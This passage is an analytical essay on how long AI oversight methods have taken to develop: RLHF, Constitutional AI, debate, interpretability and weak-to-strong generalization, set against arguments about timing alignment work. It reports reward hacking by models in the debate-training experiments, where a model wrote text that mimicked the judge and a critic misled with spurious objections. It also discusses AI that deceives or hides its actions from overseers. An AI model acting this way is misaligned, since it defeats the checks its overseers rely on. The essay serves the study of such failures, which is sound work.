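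Engineering can still be very fast by the standards of Soares's model. Barry Boehm studied 63 software projects, mostly in aerospace, and found that the most economical schedule in months was about 2.5 times the cube root of the work in person-months, so eight times as much work takes only twice as long. Hardly any project finished in less than three quarters of the most economical time, however many people worked on it. Soares's 1,000 researcher-years are 12,000 person-months. Boehm's formula gives a schedule of 57 months for that much work, with a practical minimum of about 43. If aligning AGI were like writing aerospace software, just over 200 people could do it in under five years instead of 25.

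### Whether alignment is an engineering problem yet

Another participant answered the wartime objection by saying that alignment was not yet an engineering problem with a clear specification. Boehm's programmers knew what their software had to do, whereas alignment researchers, the participant argued, did not know what a solution would involve even in principle. Once somebody had worked that out, many engineers could help build, test and improve the solution in parallel.

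In 2026 this is no longer true of all oversight research. Leike's test of AI assistance, in which people look for a planted flaw with and without a critique model, gives researchers a number to improve. A hundred teams could each try a different way of training the critique model and compare scores. But researchers can plant only flaws that they, or the models helping them, can think of. A high score therefore doesn't show that the method would catch what a much more capable system could hide, and there is no agreed test for that. Hubinger acknowledged this autumn that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which also suggests that the reply still applies to superalignment, though less to checking today's models.

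Few people appear to be working on the serial part. In the 2025 count, only eight of the 620 people worked at organisations classed as doing agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and agents are. Another four worked at an organisation devoted to theory. The count leaves out many university researchers and gives each organisation a single label, so it misses theorists working elsewhere. The number might be low because the field has neglected theory, or because most researchers have looked at it and no longer expect it to help.

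Another reply to Soares was that alignment might not need a full theory, because practical methods could be good enough for AI up to a certain level. Engineers built working steam engines about a century before anyone had a science of heat engines. But they also learned from boilers that exploded, so the comparison is reassuring only for AI systems whose failures people can survive.

A separate objection to putting serial research first is that people may need the results of parallel work to learn which questions deserve decades of thought. If researchers in Soares's model needed five years of experiments before they could identify the four chains, the whole programme would take 30 years, and those experiments would be its most urgent part. The objection therefore weakens the case for favouring theory over experiments today, but not the case for starting early.

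### How to tell which kind of work dominates

If oversight research can mostly be done in parallel, ten times as many people should produce a working method several times sooner. To measure something similar, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, then seeing at what size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Researchers could run the same experiment with human teams on an oversight task, such as helping people find more planted flaws. Neither experiment would measure any time researchers spend working out what the problem is, which is where Soares expects the longest delays.

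The history of the field can provide evidence about the serial part of the work. For each oversight method, one can list the earlier results it depended on and how long each step took. A long gap suggests serial work if people were trying throughout but could not continue without a missing idea or result. If the idea was available and nobody was working on it, more researchers could have closed the gap.

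The number of technical staff in the field roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, which provides another test. If the work is mostly parallel, the time between one advance and the next that builds on it should have fallen. If it is mostly serial, researchers should have published many more papers while that time stayed about the same.

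## How long oversight methods have taken so far

Oversight methods published since 2017 give a rough idea of how long the work takes. Four have datable histories: learning from human preferences, AI feedback guided by written principles, debate between AI systems, and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). The first two helped train chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use. Debate remains experimental, and interpretability plays only a small part in testing new models.

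The lead time of each method divides into invention, validation and adoption. Invention ends when somebody has a procedure that works on at least one problem. Validation means gathering evidence that the procedure works on the systems and tasks its inventors intended it for, and adoption is the time developers take to put it into use. These stages overlap because companies often adopt a method while others are still testing it. Researchers rarely record when they began, so the dates below start at first publication, which makes every lead time look shorter than it was.

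### Learning from human preferences

In June 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and three colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of RLHF, in which a person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one. After the person had spent less than an hour making about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot could do a backflip. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the backflip as an example of behaviour that people can judge even if they can't produce it.

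Training models on human preferences took almost five and a half years to get from simulated backflips to ChatGPT. When OpenAI tried the method on language models in 2019, the models learned to summarise articles mostly by copying out whole sentences. The raters seem to have relied on quick rules of thumb that favoured copied sentences, which are rarely inaccurate. A year later, with closer supervision of the raters, OpenAI trained a model whose summaries of Reddit posts people preferred to summaries written by humans. In January 2022, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences, became the default model for OpenAI's paying developers. Raters preferred the answers of a small version of InstructGPT to those of an ordinary GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

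Researchers spent most of the four years and seven months between the first paper and InstructGPT trying the method on harder tasks and waiting for language models worth training this way. Adoption was quick because customers preferred the resulting product. The tests had shown that the method could produce answers people prefer, but not that it would work where people prefer the wrong answer.

### Feedback guided by written principles

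Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method that replaces many of them with an AI model's judgments. The developers write a list of principles, such as that an answer should not help anyone commit a crime. The model answers a question, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train it on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model reads pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. These choices train a reward model, as human choices did before. This stage is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

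Anthropic released Claude, a chatbot trained with this method, in March 2023, three months after the paper. A few partner companies had been testing it earlier, so the method was in use before most researchers could read about it.

Three months is by far the shortest lead time here, but it depended on earlier work. Constitutional AI kept the reward model and the training process that researchers had been developing since 2017, and mainly changed who made the comparisons. Anthropic still used human comparisons to judge how helpful answers were. Counted from the 2017 paper, the lead time was five years and nine months. The shorter figure is a fair guide to how fast a company can improve an oversight method it already uses, but it gives little indication of how long a new kind of oversight would take.

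### Debate, from theory to human judges

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in May 2018 for questions whose right answer a person can't recognise even after seeing it. Two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

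Suppose one system, Alice, says there are 50,847,534 prime numbers below a billion. No person could check this by hand, but Alice can be made to state how many of the primes are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge only has to check some additions and whether that number is prime.

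Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve, generalizes the idea. A judge with limited time who sees one proposed solution can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. If the judge follows a debate between perfect players, and the number of rounds grows polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. That class contains NP and includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues called this an analogy, since real debaters don't play perfectly and real judges make mistakes.

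"AI safety via debate" (2018) tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with a small image classifier as the judge, because the dialogue models of the time were too weak to test it in ordinary language. Given six pixels of a digit, the classifier named it correctly 59.4% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two agents that could see the whole image competed to convince it by revealing six pixels.

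In December 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a weakness in debate that they called the obfuscated arguments problem. In the example of the primes, Bob knows which half of the range Alice has miscounted. In a longer, messier argument, he may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to find the faulty step. A dishonest debater could exploit this by building an argument so large that neither side could locate its flaw. A partial solution, prover-estimator debate, came in June 2025. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw, because the prover must challenge one of the estimates and defend that challenge. The method's guarantee holds only if the answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026)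 credits this design with progress on the problem and proposes another protocol.

Experiments on debate in ordinary language began in 2022. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate didn't make judges significantly more accurate in the first experiments, where people both debated and judged. In later experiments, debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did.

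The clearest early success came in February 2024 with *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al.). Two AI debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for opposing answers to a question about it, before a judge who could not read the story. They debated for three rounds, with at most 150 words each per round, and a tool marked which of their quotations came from the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and its two possible answers. They were right 78% of the time when they questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in half of the cases. AI judges scored 76% with debate, 54% with the adviser and 48% with no help. The AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when the lone adviser was.

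These judges lacked information that the debaters had, and any of them could probably have answered most of the questions after reading the story. An overseer of much more capable AI, by contrast, might see the whole problem and still find it too hard. Later in 2024, Google DeepMind researchers tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones on mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate's gains over a single adviser were smaller on these tasks.

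*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a possible reason for such uneven results. It tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming problems and logic puzzles, with the weaker model as judge. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, by 7 to 16 percentage points on a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them, though five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. If that holds more widely, the useful part of debate may be close to the critique models that Leike described to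 Filan in 2023.

People may be better judges than weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covers five experiments in which 507 people judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped the human judges, but in more than 40 experiments with weaker AI judges, its effects ranged from significant improvement to lower accuracy.

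### Debate in training

All these experiments used debate to judge answers from finished models. The 2018 proposal was to train models with debate, which is a harder test because training rewards any trick that works on the judge.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such a test in August 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In one version, the judge read each solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In another, the judge also read a critique written by the stronger model, which was rewarded for the critique when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

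Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, a failure known as reward hacking. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions included remarks written to look like the judge's own. The model's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

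The version without a critic is a simple form of the AI feedback that companies already use, so the experiment is a warning about that feedback, which took three months to reach customers. It is also good news for the method with a critic, which hasn't reached customers in eight years.

Debate also suffered from reward hacking. When critiques had no length limit, the critic soon won almost every time because the judge was biased towards long answers. A limit of 150 words or fewer solved this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a similar experiment by another team this year, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

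No company appears to have announced that it trained a released model with debate. Kenton and colleagues leave for future work the tasks where debate would be most useful, those whose answers can't be checked automatically. The invention stage isn't quite over either. In November, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proposed rebuilding the theory around what a model can learn in training, which the 2018 comparison with PSPACE doesn't address.

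### Interpretability and Amodei's race

Interpretability would let overseers look for bad aims inside a model instead of relying on its answers. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei in effect made a lead-time argument for it. He wanted a check-up, like a medical scan, with a high probability of finding faults such as a tendency to deceive or seek power. He would "bet strongly" on having one within five to ten years, but feared that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

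Five to ten years from that April is 2030 to 2035. If such AI arrived in 2027, the scan would be three to eight years late. Amodei suggested that export controls on chips might give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability. On these figures, even a two-year pause would leave the scan at least a year late. He thought partial progress would still help, since each advance lets people diagnose more problems, and he announced an intermediate goal for Anthropic of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

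Amodei's history of the field shows why he expected to need years. From 2014 to 2020, researchers studied individual neurons in networks that recognise images. Each neuron is a small unit that turns many input numbers into one output number. They found some neurons that responded to wheels, and another that detected cars by the wheels below them. When Anthropic began studying language models in 2021, most neurons seemed to respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. Researchers suspected superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

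In October 2023, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". Its researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe a model's activity in terms of features, which are combinations of neurons that together represent one concept. They later found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, though Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. In early 2025, Anthropic tested its interpretability tools by planting a fault in a model and asking several teams to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability. That September, the company included interpretability in its pre-release checks of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

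Meanwhile, confidence in the features had declined. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and that a feature that supposedly meant "God" could respond to text with no logical connection to religion. Attempts to use the maps, for example as lie detectors, generally did no better than simpler methods.

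### The return to neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had been wrong to give up on neurons. He had co-written the 2020 paper that made neurons' responses to seemingly unrelated things famous. Its best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects pointed shapes, since it also responds to foxes' faces. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's output) in one open language model have one main function. In 2023 his project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of neurons.

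The two percentages come from different models, and comparing results for the same model shows a smaller, though still large, change. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata used current AI tools to re-examine GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 project. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Because the network has not changed, the gain must come from better tools and a different idea of what counts as one meaning.

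Other groups have reached similar conclusions by different routes. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's activity takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Bible, and in both cases pushes the model towards the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

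In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activity in one model's expert layers at each step, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But a similar test on 23 open models, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), found that larger models need more active neurons for each word or word fragment, though these are a smaller share of the total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so a full explanation of what a model does would have to cover more as models grew.

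Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Nanda thinks its definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. He also doubts that researchers could ever guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron that detects pointed objects could serve a quite different purpose in combination with other neurons. An overseer looking for hidden aims needs that guarantee much more than a scientist does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, an early attempt at practical use, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover behaviours hidden in a model, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

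If Cammarata is right, much of the field spent three years building tools to work around a problem that mostly didn't exist. That would fit Soares's view that fields form around slightly wrong concepts and lose years before someone replaces them. If Nanda is right, the new papers haven't brought the scan much closer. Either way, with 2027 less than a month away, researchers still disagree about which parts of a network to study, and most of the validation that Amodei's goal requires hasn't been done.

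### The dates compared

| Method | First published | Notable tests | First use | Time from publication to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | June 2017 | Summaries, September 2020 | InstructGPT, January 2022; ChatGPT, November 2022 | 4 years 7 months; 5 years 5 months |
| Written principles | December 2022 | In the original paper | Claude, March 2023 | 3 months |
| Debate | May 2018 | Human judges, February 2024; training, August 2026 | None announced | 8 years 7 months so far |
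| Interpretability of language models | 2021 | Search for planted faults, early 2025 | One of several checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | About 4 years |

These figures depend a good deal on the start dates. Interpretability has taken about eleven years, counting from the first work on image models, and the scan Amodei wants doesn't exist yet.

The range is wide enough to affect when to start. In the earlier worked example, the warning came five years before the deadline. People who waited for that warning would finish in time if their method took as long as Constitutional AI, but five months late if it took as long as the route from the 2017 paper to ChatGPT. If it took as long as debate has so far, they would already be more than three and a half years late and still have no product. The record therefore gives more support to the premise that the lead time is unknown than to the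 claim that it is always long.

### Why some methods arrived sooner

The two methods that reached chatbots improved the product straight away. Customers noticed when a model followed instructions, and AI feedback saved Anthropic the cost of many human comparisons. Debate makes training more expensive. Kenton and colleagues needed more training steps to reach peak accuracy and more complicated software, and a company gains little from debate as long as its customers are satisfied with the answers they get. Shlegeris expects companies to do much of the alignment work for commercial reasons, which fits the first two methods much better than the other two.

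Constitutional AI also fitted into a process Anthropic was already running, whereas interpretability researchers had to build most of their tools from nothing and may now have to replace some of them.

The difficulty of testing may explain more of the delay than either cost or tools. Researchers can find out whether people prefer a model's answers by asking them, but to find out whether debate leads judges to the truth, they need questions with known answers. When they have those answers, they can train on them directly, which worked better than debate in the Google DeepMind experiment. Debate is valuable for questions without known answers, where researchers can't easily measure whether it worked. Any method for overseeing AI beyond human judgement will have the same problem, so debate is probably a better guide to its lead time than Constitutional AI is.

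Progress may also have been slow because few people were working on a method, in which case more researchers might have shortened the wait. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn’t solved* that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but that people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped.

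The main steps in the theory of debate are arguably the 2018 proposal, the obfuscated arguments problem, a 2023 protocol that reduced the computation an honest debater needs, prover-estimator debate, and the October 2026 protocol. The intervals between them are 31, 35, 19 and 16 months. The number of technical safety researchers grew over this period, so the shorter recent intervals are what one would expect if the work can largely be done in parallel. Better AI tools could also have shortened them. Four intervals are very little evidence, and someone else might choose different papers as the main steps.

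The long wait before the first language experiments had a different cause. Debate experiments need models that can argue, and none existed in 2018, so adding researchers would not have made those experiments happen much sooner.

### What the record leaves out

Four methods are a small sample, and they are the ones that became well known. A method that fails has no adoption date, so any average leaves it out and understates how long methods take. Recursive reward modelling, like debate, dates from 2018, and no company appears to have made it a standard part of training. Many other failures are barely recorded. Kenton and colleagues, for example, briefly mention two simpler ways to stop reward hacking, showing the judge two solutions at once and making the model number its steps, both of which did worse than doing nothing.

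Adoption also doesn't prove that a method is good enough. Learning from human preferences spread through the industry, but Kenton and colleagues note that other researchers have since shown it can teach models to give convincing answers that are factually flawed. If lead time has to include validation on the systems that superalignment is about, even the two successful methods are still within theirs.

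Nobody has yet validated any of the four on AI that is broadly beyond human judgement. Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer earlier this year that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt expected many methods to start failing once models were far beyond people. Researchers usually use a weak model as the judge instead, but Kenton and colleagues warn that their judge and the model it supervised had similar designs and training data. A person overseeing a superhuman system would share neither with it, and might make mistakes that experiments with two Gemini models could not reveal.

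## Whether useful oversight research has to wait for stronger models

Debate had to wait about four years for language models that could argue, and extra researchers could not have shortened that wait by much. Some people conclude from such cases that research on supervising an AI system is mostly wasted until the system exists. If they are right, the lead-time argument fails at its fifth premise, that work done before the warning will reduce the work left after it.

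The strong version of this reply is that nobody can learn anything useful about supervising very capable AI until it exists. The weak version is that each research question requires models above some level of ability, which varies by question.

In Soares's 2022 essay, an imaginary AI developer gives something close to the strong reply, saying that alignment is hard because nobody has an artificial mind to study, so building one will help. Hanson's remark that useful work usually starts from concrete designs leans the same way but allows for exceptions.

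RLHF is a clear exception, because researchers had the basic procedure working on simulated robots more than five years before ChatGPT came out. A defender of the strong reply could answer that superalignment is about a different kind of AI from ChatGPT, and that RLHF may well fail on it. This is a fair point, but researchers could still invent a method early. They just couldn't validate it early on superhuman systems, which is one case of the weak reply.

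The weak reply is hard to reject. One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay gave an example from interpretability. People can make little sense of what the parts of a small network trained on handwritten digits respond to, but they can interpret most of the corresponding parts of a deeper network trained on photographs. Someone who had studied only the small network might have given up on interpretability.

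### Which questions needed which models

| Models needed | Questions researchers can study with them |
|---|---|
| Those of 2018, such as game players, simulated robots and image classifiers | Can people teach a behaviour that they can recognise but not perform? What could an ideal judge learn from a debate between perfect players? |
| Language models of 2023 to 2026 | Do debates in ordinary language help people find the truth? Can a strong model learn a task well from a weaker model's faulty answers? How much does a model's written reasoning reveal? |
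| Models not yet built, broadly beyond human experts | Will a model trained on human judgments report what it has worked out, or what people would have said? Which oversight methods still work when no expert can check the answer? |

Researchers can study the question about perfect players with mathematics alone, without any model. The last two questions matter most for superalignment, and today's models can provide only indirect evidence about them. Amodei, quoted in Transformer, expects trouble to be especially likely as AI goes from less powerful than people to more powerful, because it will then have many more ways to hide its actions or deceive people. If he is right, a method's success before that transition may be weak evidence that it will work afterward.

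### When waiting finishes the work sooner

Stronger models can also speed up research that was already possible. People who wait for them start later but may need less time:

finish date = start date + lead time

Waiting brings the finish date forward only if each year of delay cuts the lead time by more than a year, on average. Suppose an oversight method would take eight years to develop if work began now, but four years if it began in year 3 with better models. Work that started now would finish in year 8, while work that waited would finish in year 7, because three years of delay would save four years of development. If the better models cut the lead time only to six years, waiting would push the finish to year 9.

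The early starters can switch to the stronger models in year 3 like everyone else, but the comparison assumes that they use the old ones for all eight years. If they switch, discard their earlier work and begin the four-year programme, they finish in year 7, at the same time as the people who waited. They finish sooner if their first three years produced anything useful, such as a good test or a list of ideas that don't work. Waiting is therefore faster only if early work does some harm.

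Early work can do harm by misdirecting researchers. They might spend three years building tools around a mistaken idea and then need another year to see the mistake and replace the tools. They would finish in year 8, a year after the people who waited. If Cammarata is right about neurons, interpretability has just had a setback of this kind.

Early work can also use up money needed later. Suppose a funder can afford 80 researcher-years, enough to employ twenty people for the four-year programme. If it first employs ten people for three years on early work, it has 50 researcher-years left, enough to employ twenty people for two and a half years. The early work then has to shorten the later programme by at least a year and a half, or the money will run out before the method is finished.

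The remaining danger is that oversight research speeds up AI itself. RLHF let people steer language models, but it also turned them into products that customers wanted. Suppose the deadline is year 8, and researchers who wait until year 3 to begin will finish in year 7. If starting earlier moves the finish to year 6 but also moves the deadline to year 5, the method arrives a year late. To help, early work has to bring the finish forward by more than it brings the deadline forward. Soares made this complaint about researchers who advance AI in order to study it.

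The expense of this research and its risk of hastening superintelligence vary a great deal with the kind of work. A few people writing difficult test questions will spend little and are unlikely to bring superintelligence closer, while a large project to make chatbots more helpful could spend a lot and bring it closer.

### Ord's analysis of early and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when somebody does it. Existential risks threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, and Ord used AI as his main example.

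Ord's argument for working later is that the further away a threat is, the less people can tell about its form, its likelihood and the best way to deal with it. He imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then discover that AI was not the biggest danger, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done her work anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but she would have achieved more by waiting until she knew.

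Ord weighed this against four reasons to work early. One is course setting, which means finding out whether a field is heading the wrong way and correcting its direction. The sooner this happens, the less effort people waste. Another is self-improvement, meaning any lasting gain in ability that takes little effort to maintain. A degree is more useful to a student at the start of a career than at the end, and an organisation benefits more from becoming efficient, or less likely to collapse, in its early years.

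Early work can also increase the resources available later. Money invested at a few per cent a year might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can yield much more. Ord thought that an hour spent on it early could well produce a hundred hours of other people's work. He added that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

Ord's last reason for starting early is serial depth, the subject of Soares's toy model. Builders can't put up the second storey of a skyscraper before the first, and deep research may also require a long series of steps done in order. Ord was less certain about this than about anything else on his list. The business examples he knew, for which he cited Brooks's book, suggested starting a couple of years early at most.

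He concluded that for the next decade people should put more of their effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the research on specific risks to later decades. He thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and equally plausible that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much if done early. Both figures were guesses, given without calculations. He also allowed that some early research would be necessary to find out whether a risk was real, make the subject respectable to academics, and give donors and recruits something concrete to support.

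Ord's guesses depend on how much time he thought was left. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave roughly human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, or by 2050 among the most eminent. He took this to mean that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. If Geoffrey Irving is right that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, the work can't be left for later decades. Ord's own schedule also supports not waiting, since the decade he set aside mainly for growth and direction ended in 2024.

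Even in 2014, one reader of the essay, which the Global Priorities Project also published, doubted that 25 to 35 years was a long time. Suppose AI might become dangerous in either 10 years or 50, and most safety research will happen after year 20. An early researcher then matters most if the danger comes in 10 years, because hardly anyone else will have started. So even someone who expects it to take decades can have good reason to prepare for it sooner. Another reply was that concrete research teaches people things that planning would not, so a field that spends ten years only on strategy may end up with a poor strategy.

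Ord's comparison also fits research that can be done in parallel better than research that must be done in sequence. If an hour of parallel work in 2014 was worth a tenth of an hour in 2034, a tenth as many people could do the same work in 2034, and nothing would be lost by waiting. In Soares's model, though, no number of people added in year 20 can make up for not having started a chain of steps that takes 25 years.

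### Early work aimed at the wrong kind of AI

The change from game-playing agents to language models tests Ord's worry. For much of the 2010s, the leading systems used reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and repeating those that score well. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself. Such a system never learns what people care about, because games of Go contain no information about it. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Yann LeCun and others were still debating in 2019 whether anyone could ever get AI to understand human values, according to Transformer.

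Language models are first trained to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and they learn a good deal about human values in the process. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who recently left AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough, told Transformer that models now understand human values "fairly innately". Like Ord's nearsighted researcher, someone who spent the 2010s working out how to teach values to an agent with no human concepts would have been solving a problem that developers later mostly avoided.

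Less of the early work was wasted than this suggests. A model can understand values without acting on them, so one that explains honesty well may still deceive someone. RLHF came out of research on game players and simulated robots. Reinforcement learning has also returned, and *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes it as a powerful way to improve reasoning when a program can verify the answers. The Gemini model that learned to fool its judge behaved much as people had feared game-playing agents would.

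The early ideas that lasted assumed little about how an AI system works inside. RLHF needs a person who can compare two results, and debate needs a judge who can follow an argument, whether the system is a robot controller or a chatbot. Research on how to give values to one particular kind of agent depended on that kind remaining dominant. This supports Ord's low estimate for research tied to a specific design, but his estimate looks too low for general methods of supervision. These two methods are a small sample, biased toward success because people have forgotten most of the ideas that failed. If Byrnes is right that AGI will use brain-like algorithms, much of today's work on language models could become just as outdated as the research on specific kinds of agents.

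### Weak models in place of people

OpenAI's Superalignment team made the main attempt to study the supervision of superhuman AI without access to such a system. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues argued that most earlier alignment research had either approached the problem through theory and toy examples or studied people supervising ordinary models. They proposed an analogy in which a weak model stands in for the human supervisor and a much stronger model stands in for the superhuman one.

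In the experiment, researchers first train a small model on the correct answers to a task and have it label new examples, where it makes many mistakes. They then train a large model, the student, on those faulty labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on the correct answers to find out how well the student could have done.

The student might simply learn to copy its supervisor, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues hoped it would outperform its supervisor instead, because a large model has already learned a great deal from its original training on text. If it can write complicated code, it has probably also learned something about whether code does what a user asked. The weak labels then only have to indicate which task people want done. When a student outperforms its supervisor in this way, it is called weak-to-strong generalization.

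Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the student gets:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, PGR is 15/30, or 50%. PGR is zero if the student only matches its supervisor and negative if it does worse.

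The team used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

| Task | PGR after plain training on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
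| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, and above 40% for some small gaps | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations, ignoring the preferences |

The confidence reward had the largest effect. Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it disagrees with a label, but the team added a term that favours confident predictions even when they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median PGR on the language questions rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, the added term made results slightly worse.

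In one set of experiments, each model taught a somewhat larger one, which then taught the next. This is a small version of an old plan for superalignment, in which people align a slightly superhuman system and use it to align a stronger one. This chain of teaching raised performance gap recovered (PGR) in chess, helped only a little on language questions and did not help with predicting preferences.

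Predicting preferences is the task closest to real alignment, because it is what a reward model does in RLHF. It also gave the worst results. The extra training added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, but most of the gap remained. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research, and described their improvements as proofs of concept that nobody should deploy yet.

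When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, because the student had begun to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have added about 15 points of PGR on language questions, but finding the peak requires the correct answers, which the overseers of a superhuman model wouldn't have.

PGR rose as the student grew on language questions, but in chess it fell when the student grew and the supervisor stayed the same. Extrapolating to superintelligence could therefore support either optimism or pessimism, depending on which trend is used.

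### How the experiment differs from the real problem

One difference Burns and colleagues listed is how easily a model can copy its supervisor's mistakes. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, since they learn from human writing. If people train such a model on human labels, it may give the answer a person would give instead of its own better one. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting a much smaller model's mistakes. Larger student models copied those mistakes less than smaller ones did, which may have made the results look better than they would be with human supervisors.

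Another difference is that GPT-4 had probably seen people do many of these tasks. Its training text almost certainly included simple science questions like some of those in the experiment, along with good answers. No text contains superhuman answers, so a future model would have to work them out for itself, and people might find such knowledge harder to draw out. As a partial check, the team used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a more modern network that had learned from pictures without labels. The newer network did much better than AlexNet, so a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen labelled examples beforehand.

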